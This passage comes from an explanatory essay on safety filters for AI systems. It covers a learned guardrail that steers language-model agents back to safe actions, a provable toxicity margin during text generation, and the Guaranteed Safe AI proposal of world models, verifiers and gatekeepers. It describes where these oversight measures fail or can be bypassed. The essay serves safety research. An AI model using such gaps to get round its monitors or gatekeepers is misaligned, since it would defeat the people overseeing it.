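All three filters came close to the 2% target, although the first could not detect the block. Most of the dangers in the data were evidently walls, which the first filter could avoid using the ball's position and speed.

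The 2% limit also depends on the controller. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the filters on random actions and left the extension to a planner's actions for future work. If all of a new controller's unsafe proposals involved the block but otherwise resembled those in the test, the first filter would accept about 15% of them.

### Guardrails that steer back to safety

Most guardrails for language models classify an output and block it if it looks harmful. Blocking is equivalent to switching to a backup controller that does nothing, so it is safe only when inaction is safe. A guardrail that blocked the shopping agent for two steps would leave the cart over budget. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its steering commands can cause a crash.

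Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore train a guardrail that also proposes a safe action. They define a state as safe if some policy can avoid failure from then on, which is question B. Failure means an outcome, such as a collision or an overspent budget, regardless of the words the agent used. The guardrail, a small language model with about a billion parameters, learns by trial and error in a simulator and needs no access to the agent it protects.

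In a simulated driving task, the guardrail received a text description of the car's surroundings. When it chose every action, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparable system with access to the exact state reached the goal in 85.2% of runs. The best general-purpose model tested, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, did so in 39.5%. When the guardrail protected language models of three sizes, it gave the highest success rate of the methods compared.

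These are test results, and no theorem covers the trained guardrail. Its approvals were also unreliable, because it rejected only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery attempt would fail. The filter's proof requires a backup that can keep the plant safe from every state in V, and this learned backup often could not.

The shopping test used only eight starting carts, too few to show much. With a $50 budget, the guardrail succeeded on seven of them, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model the guardrail was based on succeeded on five.

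In a third test, another language model acted as the driver and decided whether to follow the guardrail's advice. With an ordinary driver, the advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that listened only to urgent-sounding advice, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. Pandya and colleagues had given the guardrail the correct steering action, so the test mainly measured how well it could persuade the driver. Engineers can measure a car's maximum braking, but there is no comparable limit on how much advice can change a person's behavior.

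Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and that many tasks for AI agents have no such simulator. If the simulator leaves out some way of losing money, a guardrail trained in it is not trained to avoid that loss.

### A margin during text generation

Text generation can have equations of motion if one idealises the language model. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, represents each *token* (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers and changes these lists layer by layer. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, treat depth in the network as time, so that the tokens move continuously:

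dy/dt = f(t, y) + g(t, y₁) u

Here y contains all the tokens, f is the transformer's own effect on them, and u is a correction to the first token, y₁. A classifier gives the last token a toxicity score, and the *clearance* h is the distance between that score and the permitted maximum. The correction reaches the last token only through the transformer's attention mechanism. The correction first affects the clearance's rate of change, much as a drone's motors change its speed before its position.

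Earlier filters only kept the clearance h from becoming negative. Singh and colleagues choose a minimum clearance ε and a higher target, and use a function that grows without limit as h approaches ε. They prove that h never falls below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower. For example, with ε = 0.1 and a target of 0.3, text that starts with a clearance of 0.2 keeps a clearance of at least 0.2.

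The proof requires a smooth classifier, a correction that can always influence the score, and a starting state that is not already approaching the limit too fast. It also assumes that corrections can be any size, so the guarantee doesn't apply if they are limited. This assumption removes much of the difficulty, since a drone with unlimited brakes could stop at any distance from a fence.

Singh and colleagues model disturbances by replacing u with u + d, where d has a known maximum size. A disturbance can then affect the system only in ways that a correction could, so the filter can overcome it with a larger correction. Wind on the drone fits this model because it adds to the same acceleration that the motors control.

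In the language model, this assumption covers errors in applying the correction but not errors in f, the model of the transformer itself. An error in f can change the last token's score directly, before a correction to the first token has any effect. For the drone, W had to include errors in the plant model. For the language model, the main theorem on disturbances excludes errors in f, and Singh and colleagues only sketch how to include them.

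The theorem also leaves out the separate layers of real transformers, the random choice of words, and corrections applied in steps. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models, and their simulation had only two tokens moving on a circle. Over 150 trials, the median smallest clearance from the toxicity limit was 0.340 with the new filter, compared with 0.080 with an earlier one, but the typical size of the correction rose from 0.43 to 24.2. The clearance still fell below ε in 1.3% of trials, probably because the simulation updated the correction in steps. With hostile disturbances of size 0.1, 18% of trials crossed the toxicity limit itself, compared with 55% for the earlier filter, though the new filter ran without the extra allowance for disturbances that the theorem provides.

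### Guaranteed safe AI and the missing world model

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a similar approach for AI in general, with three parts:

- a *world model* that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier* that proves the AI meets the specification in the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't

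The AI may remain a black box. For self-driving cars, the paper proposes adding monitors that check the world model's assumptions during operation and switch to a backup if those assumptions fail. The paper is a research proposal and doesn't prove that an adequate world model exists for any open-ended task.

It grades world models from level 0, where there is no world model, to level 5. A trained black-box simulator, like the camera robots' world models, is at level 1. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the model fully, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is consistent with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the proof covers every possible world.

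Critics object that the world is too complicated to model reliably. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most 0.1% at each step, a guarantee over 1,000 steps still holds with a probability of at least 0.999^1000, which is about 37%. But someone has to justify the 0.1%, and in an open-ended setting that may be as hard as building the model.

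They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI needs to find only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, whereas a verifier must account for everything that might go wrong. Finally, they reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a real advantage, though the assumptions may still be false.

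Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, develops the first reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model only has to predict a range of possibilities that includes what actually happens. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is vague but can still support a proof. The drone's disturbance set works the same way.

In a comment on the post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that such ranges can be both reliable and narrow enough to be useful. He thinks the approach suits well-understood, closed domains, and that a real guarantee would make monitoring during operation pointless. The point about monitoring is weak because the guarantee is conditional and a monitor can check its conditions. The objection about useful ranges is much stronger. Another commenter asks how anyone could construct such a range for human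 psychology. A car's designers can assume a maximum walking speed for pedestrians, but a range that covered everything a person might do after reading a message would rule out almost every message.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replies that a "gatekeeper" can stand between the AI and the equipment it uses. The AI must supply a proof that its output meets a specification, and the gatekeeper checks the proof before letting the output through. His example is a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The gatekeeper needs no model of human biology, because the board has already judged which sequences are safe. Engineers must still ensure that nobody can bypass the gatekeeper or tamper with the machine.
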